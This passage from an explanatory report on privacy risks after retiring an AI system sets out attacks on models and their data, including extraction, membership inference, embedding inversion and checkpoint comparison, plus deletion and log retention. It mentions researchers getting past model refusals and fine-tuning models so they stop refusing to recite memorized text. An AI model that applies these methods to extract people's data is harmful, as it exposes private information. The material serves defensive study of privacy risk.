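Two risks remain for the people whose data an organization holds, and Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, separate them. Dataset risk comes from storing the data, and an ordinary breach is an example. Model risk is the additional risk from training a model on the data, for instance if someone reconstructs a record from the weights. At time *t*, a person's total risk is

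*R*(*t*) = *R*data(*t*) + *R*model(*t*).

Neither term can be negative, so a person's cumulative risk never falls while the organization keeps the data or the model.

While the dataset and the model both exist, the dataset is usually the larger risk. A thief who has the letter archive can read it, and the weights add little beyond evidence of which letters the bank trained on. Model risk matters most once the bank has deleted the letters and kept the weights, because everyone may assume the information is gone.

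### Extracting memorized text

People often use "memorization" and "extraction" interchangeably. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains the difference: memorization is a fact about a model's weights, and extraction is a fact about its output. A model can store a passage that nobody manages to get out of it. The standard test for extraction has three steps:

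1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens.
3. Check whether it continues with the other 50, word for word.

Researchers treat 50 tokens, about 37 English words, as the minimum for a convincing match, because a model can produce a shorter match by coincidence.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often apparent extraction is coincidence. It tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training set and 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages correctly. The newer passages implied a false-positive rate of 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be ordinary predictability. With 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74%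 and 0.04%. This kind of comparison offers a practical test of "beyond what the attacker would have known", because results on passages the model never saw show how often it can guess correctly.

Some models have memorized far more of particular books. In the 2025 paper *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper and colleagues report rebuilding a highly memorized book from a single prompt containing some of its text. Using a newer book by the same author as the comparison, they found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 queries. The rest of the memorized text was in the weights at probabilities too low to appear in practice.

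The number of queries follows from a simple formula. If a model produces a certain text with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If one of the bank's checkpoints outputs a customer's full account number once in 10,000 attempts, an intruder would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. On a live service with 40 handlers, somebody might notice that many prompts. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the same prompts at home, and the bank will have no record of them.

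Extraction can also work through an ordinary service, without the weights. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave four commercial models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They first had to get around refusals by Claude and GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures are not a ranking, and most of their attempts on eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is an extreme case because, unlike the bank's letters, it is copied and quoted all over the internet.

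### A disputed result on fine-tuning

A thief who has the weights can also train them further, which may stop the model from refusing to recite memorized text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a test of this on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The researchers fine-tuned each model on some books, gave it plot summaries of other books, and collected 100 attempts to reproduce each excerpt. Their main measure suggested that a model could reproduce as much as 85 to 90% of a book.

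Cooper, who helped develop rival measures, argues that the 85 to 90% figure is invalid because it counts any match of five words, such as "two cups on the table", and the summaries sometimes contained phrases from the book. The study also had no comparison with books that the models had never seen. Cooper disputes the size of the effect but accepts that some of the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction, and that fine-tuning can bring out text memorized in earlier training. The bank should therefore not rely on a retired model's refusals to protect what it has memorized, but the figure is a poor guide to how much a thief would get.

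### Names, addresses and account numbers

Personal details are shorter than book passages, and an attacker may know more or less about the person concerned. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) distinguishes three forms of memorization by what the prompt has to contain. Applied to an account number at the bank, they are:

- **Verbatim:** the model gives the number after the exact words that came before it in the letter.
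- **Associative:** the model gives the number when the prompt contains the customer's name or similar information.
- **Extractable:** the model gives the number in reply to a general request, such as one for a list of account numbers.

An intruder who has never seen the letters but knows a customer's name can try the associative form. Without a name, the intruder has to rely on the extractable form. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that demonstrated this form by giving GPT-J-6B, an older open-weight model, a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the Enron emails in the model's training data.

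The researchers could check each address against those emails, which a thief usually can't do. A model asked for an address will almost always write something that looks like one, so the intruder at the bank would end up with a mix of real and invented account numbers and need some other way to tell them apart.

The bank also can't easily predict which details its model has memorized. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of times a personal detail appeared in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in whether a fine-tuned model memorized and revealed it. Details in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the models memorized them only at a learning rate about ten times higher. An engineer who searched the letters for repeated account numbers could easily miss the ones that leak.

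### Membership inference on a fine-tuned model

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker must already have the text and is only testing whether the model was trained on it. The result can still be sensitive. For example, someone who finds a draft complaint on a shared computer could use an old checkpoint to learn whether the customer sent it.

The bank's situation suits the attacker well because anyone can download the model it started from. An attack by Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, uses that original model for comparison:

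1. Run the letter through both the bank's checkpoint and the original model, and record how probable each one finds every token of the letter.
2. Keep only the positions where the checkpoint's own first guess was wrong. Where it guessed right, training had little left to change.
3. At those positions, add up all the increases in log probability from the original model to the checkpoint, and separately all the decreases.
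4. Divide the increases by the decreases. A high ratio suggests that the letter was in the training set.

If the increases add up to 1.8 and the decreases to 0.2, for example, the ratio is 9. For a letter that the bank never used, the two sums might both be 0.5, which gives a ratio of 1.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on news articles and tested an attack that tries to identify which articles were in the training set. They set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged 1% of articles outside the training set, and it correctly flagged 99.0% of those in it. When they instead used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones, the attack caught 17.6%. They tried only one LoRA configuration, but the choice of training method clearly matters, and the bank makes that choice years before the model is retired.

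### Does membership inference work on large models?

Researchers disagree about whether attacks can tell which documents a model was trained on when its training data covers large parts of the internet. Many early tests compared training documents from before a certain date with other documents from after it. A successful attack might therefore only have told older documents from newer ones, through names or topics in the news. Simple programs that did not use the model did better than the published attacks on some of these tests.

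*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) applied one of the most powerful known attacks to models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its AUC, the chance that it scores a random training document higher than a random document outside the training data, stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

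In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (October 2026) ran a cleaner experiment. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's training, adding one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. They compared the result with the published model, which was trained on the same data without the additions and is a closer match than any real attacker would have.

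Even so, the main attack detected only 3.8% of the documents the new model had seen once, at a 1% false-positive rate, with an AUC of 0.767. A refined version detected 8.8%. Attacks with no comparison model did barely better than guessing. The main attack detected 79% of the documents the model had seen eight times, although this figure is based on only about 100 pairs.

Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 pairs, a statistical test had an 80% chance of showing that the model had trained on the added documents. An attacker who had only the published checkpoint from before this stage would need 87 pairs. Either way, the attacker needs similar documents that the model did not train on, because training on some physics papers, for example, also makes other physics papers more probable.

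The two sides of the dispute are mostly describing different cases. A document is hard to detect if a large model trained on it only once, but often easy to detect if it was in a small fine-tuning set. The bank's situation is closer to the fine-tuning case. Its letters become easier to detect if each month's training continues from the previous month's weights and reuses the old letters, because the final checkpoint will then have been trained on the earliest letters about 36 times.

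A high detection rate can still leave an attacker unsure. Suppose the attacker has a pile of letters and the bank trained on 1% of them. The 99.0% attack flags nearly all of those, but it also flags 1% of the other 99%, so half of the flagged letters would be false alarms. With the 3.8% attack, about 96% would be false alarms.

### Reconstructing text from a search index

A retrieval index often stores each passage as an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a separate embedding model computes to represent the passage's meaning. Many indexes also store the text itself, which an intruder can simply read. An engineer who deletes the text but keeps the embeddings may not realize that the numbers still contain information about what the text said.

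Embedding inversion turns the numbers back into text. One established method works like this:

1. The attacker runs millions of public passages through the same embedding model and keeps the results.
2. The attacker trains a second model to guess a passage from its embedding.
3. For a stolen embedding, that model makes a first guess.
4. The attacker computes the guess's own embedding and compares it with the stolen one.
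5. A third model uses the difference to correct the guess, and the last two steps repeat.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tried this on two commercial embedding models and an older open one. With up to five corrections, they recovered the exact text, ignoring capitalization and spacing, of 47.4% of health-related prompts and 24.5% of general prompts from embeddings by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. All the texts were between 60 and 80 characters long, and many of the health prompts may have followed common patterns such as "What are the symptoms of". The result suggests that a thief could read subject lines or one-sentence notes in the bank's index, but it doesn't show how much of a full-page reply could be recovered.

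Adding a little random noise to the embeddings is a weak defense. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) presents a method that still works on slightly noisy embeddings and doesn't need a new inversion model for each embedding model.

Retirement seems to offer some protection against embedding inversion, because the company behind an embedding model may withdraw it. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compared six inversion methods and found that all of them needed either access to the embedding model or information leaked from its owner's system, usually texts paired with their embeddings. An attacker who arrived after the withdrawal without such information could not use any of them.

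*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way around this. Different embedding models arrange similar texts in similar patterns, so a program can learn to translate an unknown model's embeddings into a known model's without any text that both have embedded. The attacker then inverts the translated embeddings. In the best case, this revealed some information, such as names, dates or a lunch order, about 80% of a sample of 50 emails, as judged by GPT-4o. The method worked well with 50,000 embeddings to learn from and badly with 10,000, so a small index is safer from it than a large one.

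An outsider can also learn about a system's design from its index if the endpoint still accepts queries. Without seeing any embeddings, Raelijohn and colleagues identified which embedding model a search system used. They sent it questions, noted which documents it returned, and ruled out every candidate model that would have returned different ones. This requires a copy of the documents and a list of candidates that includes the right model. If the bank's policies are public, an outsider might have both.

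### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose a customer asks the bank to remove her letter. The engineers retrain the assistant from the publisher's weights without the letter, which is a thorough form of machine unlearning. However, they leave last month's checkpoint in the store. Although the new model contains no information about the letter, a thief who has both models may learn more about it than the old model alone would have revealed.

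Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, demonstrated the attack. The thief starts with a piece of the removed text, such as the customer's name and the date. Both models then assign a probability to each possible next token, and the thief combines them:

log *q* = log *p*new + *w*(log *p*old − log *p*new).

Here *q* is a score for each token and *w* controls how much to exaggerate the difference between the models. The thief considers only tokens to which the old model assigns a reasonably high probability, picks the one with the highest score, adds it to the text and repeats.

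With *w* = 2, the score *q* is the old probability squared divided by the new one. Say the old model gives the digit 1 a probability of 40% and the digit 4 a probability of 30%, while the new model gives them 40% and 10%. Using the old model alone, the thief would choose 1. The combined scores are 0.4 for 1 and 0.9 for 4, so the thief chooses 4, the digit that became less likely when the letter disappeared.

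Wu and colleagues tested this on invented medical notes. The new model alone reproduced none of the removed notes exactly, the old model reproduced 14%, and the two together reproduced 21%. On news articles, using both models instead of one raised exact recovery from 10.1% to 22.4% for Phi-1.5, a small model, but only from 38.4% to 43.8% for Llama-2-7B. These news tests made the generous assumption that the attacker already had the first half of each text.

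In these tests, most of the danger came from the old checkpoint alone. Comparing it with the newer one adds to the danger and may also point a thief to the customers who most wanted the bank to remove their data. The bank also adds new letters to the training set each month, which would blur the difference between checkpoints, but this may not help much. In the tests, comparing checkpoints still recovered more than using the old one alone, even when up to ten times as much unrelated text was added as had been removed.

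Adding enough random noise during training reduced the attack's success to roughly what it was with the old model alone, but the new model then performed barely better than one with no fine-tuning.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

Noise of the right kind and amount can provide a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Let *D* and *D′* be two training sets that differ in one letter, and let *A* be a training program that makes random choices. The program is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible trained models,

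Pr[*A*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) is in *S*].

Under differential privacy, adding one letter to the training set or removing one can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) sets how much difference is allowed. Mauri and Damiani's definition of a confidential training set allows no difference at all, a condition that almost no useful model can satisfy.

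The guarantee limits what any attacker can conclude, including one who has the weights. By Bayes' rule, an attacker's odds that a letter was in the training set, after studying the model, equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of those two probabilities. The ratio is at most *e*^ε, so

posterior odds ≤ *e*^ε × prior odds.

An attacker who starts out 1% sure has odds of 1 to 99. If ε = 1, *e*^ε is about 2.72, so the odds rise to at most 2.72 to 99 and the attacker can be at most about 2.7% sure. If ε = 8, *e*^ε is about 2,981 and the limit is about 97%.

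| ε | *e*^ε | Highest possible certainty, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 16.9% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% |

These figures are upper limits. A model with ε = 8 might reveal very little, but the guarantee no longer rules out an attack that identifies training letters with near certainty. With ε = 1, no attack can identify more than 2.7% of the training letters at a 1% false-positive rate, so the 99.0% result would be impossible. Common training methods offer a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small probability of exceeding the limit.

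The guarantee is weaker at the bank than it first appears, because the values of ε add up over letters and checkpoints. The guarantee covers one letter, and a customer may have written five. With ε = 1 per letter, the ceiling for that customer rises from 2.7% to 60%. Similarly, if each of 36 training runs used the same letter with ε = 0.1, a thief with one checkpoint could be at most 1.1% sure, but a thief with all of them could be up to 27% sure. The bank accepted lower model quality to get this protection, and keeping a single checkpoint would preserve much more of it.

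The guarantee also covers only the trained models. It does nothing for a prompt log or an index that contains the same customer's letter.

### If nobody can query the model

An obvious objection is that these attacks need a working model, and a retired one is offline. Against an outsider who can only send prompts, the objection is right. Closing the endpoint stops new queries, and it costs the bank nothing once the handlers have moved to the new assistant. Its force depends on what each attack needs:

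| Attack | Are queries to a service enough? | What still works after the service closes |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Yes | The same attack on a copy of the weights, with no limits or logs |
| Membership inference | Only if the service reports token probabilities | The same attack on a copy of the weights |
| Embedding inversion | No, the attacker needs stored embeddings | The same attack on a copy of the index |
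| Comparison of checkpoints | Only if both versions report token probabilities | The same attack on two copies, or on one copy and saved results from the other |

Given this objection, the question is who can get the files rather than who can use the service. A thief might take the weights from a poorly protected store. An engineer with legitimate access might be curious about a neighbor's complaint, much like the healthcare workers Newatia and colleagues mention who look up patients' records. A backup may hold a checkpoint that the bank has deleted everywhere else. The experiments show what a thief could recover, but none of them measured how often any of this happens.

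Removing a model from one interface may leave other ways to reach it. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had reproduced nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book, was gone from Claude's chat interface by November 29, 2025. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models, so the memorized text should still exist on its servers.

A new model built from a retired one can also retain what the old model memorized. Banaei and colleagues put their model through the full post-training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, and 89% of the average effect of seeing a document once remained. If the bank builds its next assistant by fine-tuning the old one's last checkpoint, outsiders' letters will again reach a model that learned from the old complaints, even if every original file is locked away.

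Attacks also improve after a model is archived. On one fine-tuned model, the best earlier membership attack identified 17.5% of training texts at a 1% false-positive rate, and a newer one by Ilić and colleagues identified 66.3%. If a bank tested its last checkpoint on retirement day, found little leakage and archived it for ten years, a new attack could overturn that result at any time.

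## Keeping logs, deleting models and proving deletion

Deleting a retired system's files is the surest way to stop attacks on them, but the bank may still need its prompt log to settle disputes like the one over Priya's letter. Keeping the log longer gives intruders more chances to steal it.

### A log that anyone could read

In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz examined DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just attracted wide attention. Wiz reports that within minutes they found a DeepSeek database on the internet that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries, including API keys (the secret codes programs use to log in to services) and users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek promptly secured the database after Wiz alerted the company.

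The researchers avoided intrusive queries, and their account doesn't show whether anyone else had copied the log. But anyone who found the database had full control over it. After such an exposure, an owner can no longer rely on the log in a dispute, because a stranger could have changed it. The missing password therefore created threats of disclosure, tampering and repudiation, and the API keys could have led to elevation of privilege in other systems.

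A 30-day retention limit would not have removed any of the entries, because the oldest dated from January 6, less than a month before Wiz announced the exposure. Limits matter more for logs that have built up over years. If the bank receives letters at a steady rate and keeps prompts for 12 months instead of 36, a thief gets a third as many. The bank still needs access controls, and its logging program should remove passwords and keys before it writes an entry.

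### LINDDUN and the need to deny

LINDDUN is a list of privacy threats developed at KU Leuven in Belgium and inspired by STRIDE. Its seven types are linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and non-compliance. LINDDUN counts non-repudiation as a threat, although STRIDE treats it as a property to protect.

The Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks* describes a woman in a place where abortion is illegal who searches for nearby abortion clinics. Police could request her search history, and prosecutors could use it against her. She may need to be able to deny the search, and a complete, tamper-evident log would make that harder.

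The two lists protect different people. Priya approves letters in the bank's name, so a customer who relies on one has good reason to want proof of who approved it. But if Priya asks the assistant a private question about her own debts, the bank doesn't need to keep proof of that for years, and she could suffer if a colleague read it. The same is true of a customer who mentions a gambling problem while complaining about a fee.

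MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools* lists two useful questions under non-repudiation: whether users can act without creating permanent records, and whether an organization keeps logs longer than necessary. The bank's engineers could ask both questions about each field in the log. Priya's name and the time of her approval are worth keeping for years, but the full text of her prompts is not.

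LINDDUN also defines data disclosure more broadly than STRIDE does. Its definition includes collecting or processing more data than necessary, even in a perfectly secure system. The bank already has each complaint in its letter archive, so the prompt log doesn't need a second copy. It could instead record the letter's number and a hash of the letter, which would reveal any later change to the archived copy.

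Hashes also let the bank delete old prompts from a tamper-evident log without breaking its hash chain. Deletion would normally break the chain, because an auditor needs every record to recompute it. If the chain contains a hash of each text instead of the text itself, the bank can delete the text and keep the hash, and the auditor can still check the chain.

However, a plain hash of a short text is easy to reverse by guessing. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and a computer can hash them all in minutes. The logging program should add a long random value to each text before hashing it, store that value with the text, and delete both together.

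### A court order to keep deleted chats

OpenAI normally deletes a ChatGPT conversation from its systems within 30 days of a user deleting it. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and other news organizations, US magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". She wanted to find out whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

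OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered its free and most paid consumer plans, its Team plan, and most use of its models by outside developers. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu plans, or business customers with "zero data retention" agreements. OpenAI never stores prompts or answers for customers with these agreements, so it had nothing to preserve. Not recording prompts is a stronger safeguard than scheduling their deletion, because a company can change the schedule or a court can override it.

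OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI must also continue preserving output from accounts linked to websites that the news organizations identified. A chat that a user deleted in June 2025, expecting it to be gone in July, may therefore still be on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI says that only a small, audited legal and security team can access the stored chats.

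The dispute then turned to other logs. In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized chats (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). That is a tiny share of the tens of billions of logs that OpenAI keeps in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

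In July 2026 the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of hiding and destroying evidence. They alleged that the company destroyed millions of chat histories (Crane-Newman, *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI*). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", and in August it argued that it had not violated the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

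Users complained that OpenAI kept too much data, and its opponents complained that it destroyed too much. A reliable record of deletions would help answer both complaints. It would list what the company deleted, when and under which rule, without repeating the content.

### Minimum and maximum periods

The EU AI Act requires both providers of high-risk systems and the organizations that use them to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though data protection law can override this minimum. Article 18 also requires providers to keep technical documentation and certain other records available for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. A provider that retired a high-risk system after three years would have to keep these documents for another seven.

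By contrast, Article 5 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organization keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purposes require, though it doesn't set a specific period. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions for legal duties and legal claims.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. Technical documentation needs few customers' names, so keeping it for ten years is easy to justify. Prompts are full of personal details, so the bank needs a specific reason to keep them beyond any legal minimum. The possibility of a future complaint is too vague, because it would justify keeping them forever. A better reason would specify the kind of complaint and how long a customer has to make it.

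### Deleting files, backups and keys

ETSI's Principle 13 has two provisions on the end of an AI system's life. One requires an organization that decommissions a model or system to involve the people responsible for its data and to "securely delete applicable data and configuration details". The other requires secure disposal when an organization transfers training data or a model to someone else. Neither provision defines secure deletion, mentions backups or requires evidence of deletion.

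More detailed guidance comes from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, replaced its 2014 advice on making stored data unrecoverable. The July 2025 draft from NIST describes three methods:

- **Clear** overwrites data or resets a device through its ordinary commands. It defeats simple recovery tools.
- **Purge** defeats even advanced laboratory techniques but may leave the device usable.
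- **Destroy** also makes recovery infeasible, and leaves the device unable to store data.

Overwriting every file that a user can see may not erase all the data. In the draft's example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical space, but the user can reach only 900. The drive may move data in and out of the other 124 gigabytes to spread wear, so old data could survive there. Overwriting a drive many times, once common practice with up to 39 passes, adds very little protection. The draft recommends purging or destroying the drive instead.

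Because the bank can't reach the physical drives behind its cloud storage, cryptographic erasure may be the only practical way to purge the data. The bank encrypts the data before storing them and later destroys the key, which leaves only unreadable text. Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage* reports that Google Cloud has relied entirely on this method to sanitize its storage media since November 2025. Customers are still responsible for deleting their own data.

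Destroying a key takes a fraction of a second and also makes encrypted backups unreadable. It can fail in several ways:

- The bank turned on encryption in the second year, and unencrypted letters from the first year remain on the same drive.
- A backup of the key survives, perhaps in the same archive as the data.
- An outside company holds a copy of the key.
- An intruder copied the encrypted letters earlier and later finds a way to break the encryption.

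The draft warns against trusting cryptographic erasure on devices with backed-up keys unless the organization is confident about where those keys went. The bank needs a backup key, because losing its only key would destroy records it still needs. It should keep the backup key outside its ordinary backups and list it for destruction.

### Removing data from a model

A model's weights are files, so the bank can delete an unwanted checkpoint the same way it deletes a letter. Deletion is harder when a customer asks the bank to remove her letter and the bank wants to keep a model trained on it.

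Suppose *F* is the part of the training set to forget and *R* is the rest. The standard solution is to train a new model on *R* alone. Machine unlearning tries to turn the existing model into something close to that new model with less computation. Newatia and colleagues point out that most methods need *F* to remove its effects. Organizations also tend to process deletion requests in batches, sometimes collected over months, so a request can lead them to keep the data until they process the batch.

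Their own method, RELOAD, avoids this by saving some information at the end of training. For each weight, the training program records the gradient, which shows how the model's total error would change if that weight increased slightly. Because the total error is a sum over all training examples,

gradient(*F*) = gradient(*D*) − gradient(*R*).

If the gradient for one weight is 5 over all the letters and 3 over the remaining ones, the removed letter accounted for 2. The bank can calculate this after deleting the letter. RELOAD then works in three steps:

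1. Change every weight slightly in the direction that increases the error on *F*.
2. Reset the weights that appear most closely tied to *F*.
3. Train the model briefly on data from *R* to repair the damage.

Newatia and colleagues showed that the second step matters in a test on photographs of house numbers, where they tried to make a model forget the digit 8. After the first step, the model still recognized an 8, but after the second it called the digit a 2. On Llama-2-7B, the whole process removed information about chosen entities in under eight minutes and used less than 0.025% of the remaining data.

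The inventors ran these tests themselves, and the tests mostly measure how closely the result resembles a retrained model. Even a perfectly retrained model can help a thief who also has an old checkpoint. The bank would also have to protect the saved gradients, although Newatia and colleagues argue that nobody could easily reconstruct training examples from them.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025) found that unlearning can hide information without removing it. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget. The figure rose to 83% after quantization, a common way of saving memory by rounding a model's weights, in this case to four bits each. These unlearning methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo the change, just as 3.2 and 3.4 both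 round to 3.

A thief can also retrain a stolen model to recover unlearned information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger fine-tuned models on some of the facts the models were supposed to have forgotten. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on other, unrelated facts from the same set.

The bank already retrains every month, so it has a simpler option than unlearning. If each run starts from the publisher's weights, the bank can leave the customer's letter out of the next training set and delete the older checkpoints. Unlearning would also spoil a checkpoint the bank was keeping as evidence, because the altered weights would have a different hash from the model that wrote a disputed letter and could produce different drafts.

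### Why deletion is hard to prove

NIST's draft recommends a certificate for each device after sanitization. It records the device's serial number, the method and tool, how somebody verified the result, and who signed for it. This is good evidence that the bank destroyed one copy. To conclude that no copy remains, an auditor needs three things to be true:

1. The bank's list of copies is complete.
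2. The bank destroyed every copy on the list.
3. Nobody made another copy in the meantime.

Certificates support only the claim that an organization sanitized particular devices. The draft acknowledges that if the organization loses track of its devices before sanitization, its records won't show that it sanitized all of them.

An auditor can partly check the list by counting checkpoints and certificates. If the forgotten training job had kept running for a year, its records would show 48 checkpoints, but the bank would have only 36 certificates. The count would not reveal a copy that an engineer made on a laptop, though records of who downloaded the weights might, if the bank kept them.

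Technical tests can also provide evidence against a claim of deletion but can't confirm it. If an auditor finds a customer's account number in a model that the bank claims to have retrained without her letter, the claim is probably false. If the auditor finds nothing, the model may still contain the number, or the bank may have a copy of the old model elsewhere.

A false claim of deletion is a form of repudiation because nobody can disprove it. The usual remedy is to log the action, but an owner who secretly keeps a copy may do nothing that a log could record. The next best evidence is a record of everything that should have been deleted, maintained by someone with no reason to hide a copy.

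### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered several companies to delete models as well as data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, had promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts. In a 2021 case, the FTC alleged that until at least October 2019 the company kept them indefinitely. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, along with any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos or videos.

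The FTC had imposed a similar requirement on Cambridge Analytica in 2019, covering algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2022 it required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built with data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. A 2023 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to make similar deletions and to tell third parties to delete images and the algorithms they had developed from them.

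Such orders remove some of the benefit of collecting data unlawfully, because a company can't delete the photos and keep the product it made from them. Proving deletion is still a problem, because the FTC depends largely on what a company reports about its own systems, although the company risks penalties if it lies. A bank that faced a similar order without records of which letters trained which model might have to delete all its models to be sure of complying.

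### Datasets that stayed in use after withdrawal

Deletion is harder still once an owner has shared the data. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined about 1,000 papers that cited three collections of images of people. Their creators had withdrawn two of the collections, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's DukeMTMC, in 2019 after criticism over privacy and surveillance, but researchers kept using both in later papers. Copies remained online, sometimes inside new datasets with different names, as did models trained on the images.

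LAION-5B, a list of links to billions of images, had a similar history. Its publisher withdrew it in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found that some links led to child sexual abuse material, and released a cleaned version the following year. By then, people had been using image generators trained on parts of the original for more than a year.

The owners in these cases couldn't list everyone who had a copy, but the bank can if it never publishes its training set and records each contractor who receives part of it. A contract should require the contractor to delete the letters by a set date and to require the same of anyone it shares them with.

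### A retention schedule for the bank

Suppose customers have six years to sue the bank over a letter. Under the schedule below, the bank keeps evidence about its promises for six years and everything else for shorter periods. These periods are illustrative, and the bank would have to check them against local rules on complaints.

| What the bank keeps | Why | How long | Who holds the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
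| Approvals, with the handler's name, time, versions and a hash of the letter | To settle who approved a letter | Six years after the letter | Records office |
| Letters sent to customers | To show what the bank promised | Six years after the letter | Records office |
| Text of prompts, retrieved passages and drafts | To trace errors and attacks | 12 months | Security team |
| Replaced checkpoints and their training sets | To go back if the new model fails | One month after replacement | Engineers |
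| Final checkpoint and its training set | To investigate late complaints | 12 months after retirement | Records office and security team together |
| Retrieval index, including embeddings | To restart the old assistant if the new one fails | One month after retirement | Engineers |
| Dated policy documents | To show which rules applied | Six years after a policy ends | Nobody, because they contain no personal data |
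| Backups | To recover from accidents | 35 days | Backup team |
| List of copies and record of deletions | To support claims of deletion | Six years after the last deletion | Records office |

Under this arrangement, the engineers who run the assistant can't read old prompts or destroy evidence of their own mistakes. The bank's external auditor already receives the latest hashes of the approval log. It could also receive those of the deletion record, so that the records office couldn't rewrite either one undetected.

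The security team can encrypt each month's prompts with a new key and destroy the key 12 months after the month ends, which also makes the copies in the backups unreadable. Destroying a key erases every customer's prompts for that month, so if one customer has a right to immediate erasure, the engineers must delete her entries individually. The last backup containing them will expire up to 35 days later. If the engineers restore a backup during that time, they have to repeat the deletion, so the list of deletions must be stored separately from the data.

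A lawsuit or an ombudsman's inquiry can interrupt the deletion schedule. Before destroying a month's key, the security team should copy the relevant prompts to a separate store with its own key, as OpenAI did with its segregated chats. Somebody should also record who ordered the exception and when to review it, or the separate store may become another forgotten artifact.

Under this schedule, if a customer disputes Priya's letter four years later, the bank can still show that she approved it and exactly what it promised, but not which passages the assistant retrieved or why the draft contained the wrong time limit. The bank would have to honor or contest the promise without knowing what caused the mistake. In return, it avoids storing every customer's prompts for six years.

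## Whether retirement is a recurring security gap

The bank could leave a training job running, forget a working password or send letters to a deleted bucket. These examples show what can go wrong after retirement, but not how often it does. The claim that retirement is a recurring security gap goes further, and depends on an argument like this:

1. Weights, data and passwords remain useful to attackers after the owner stops using a system.
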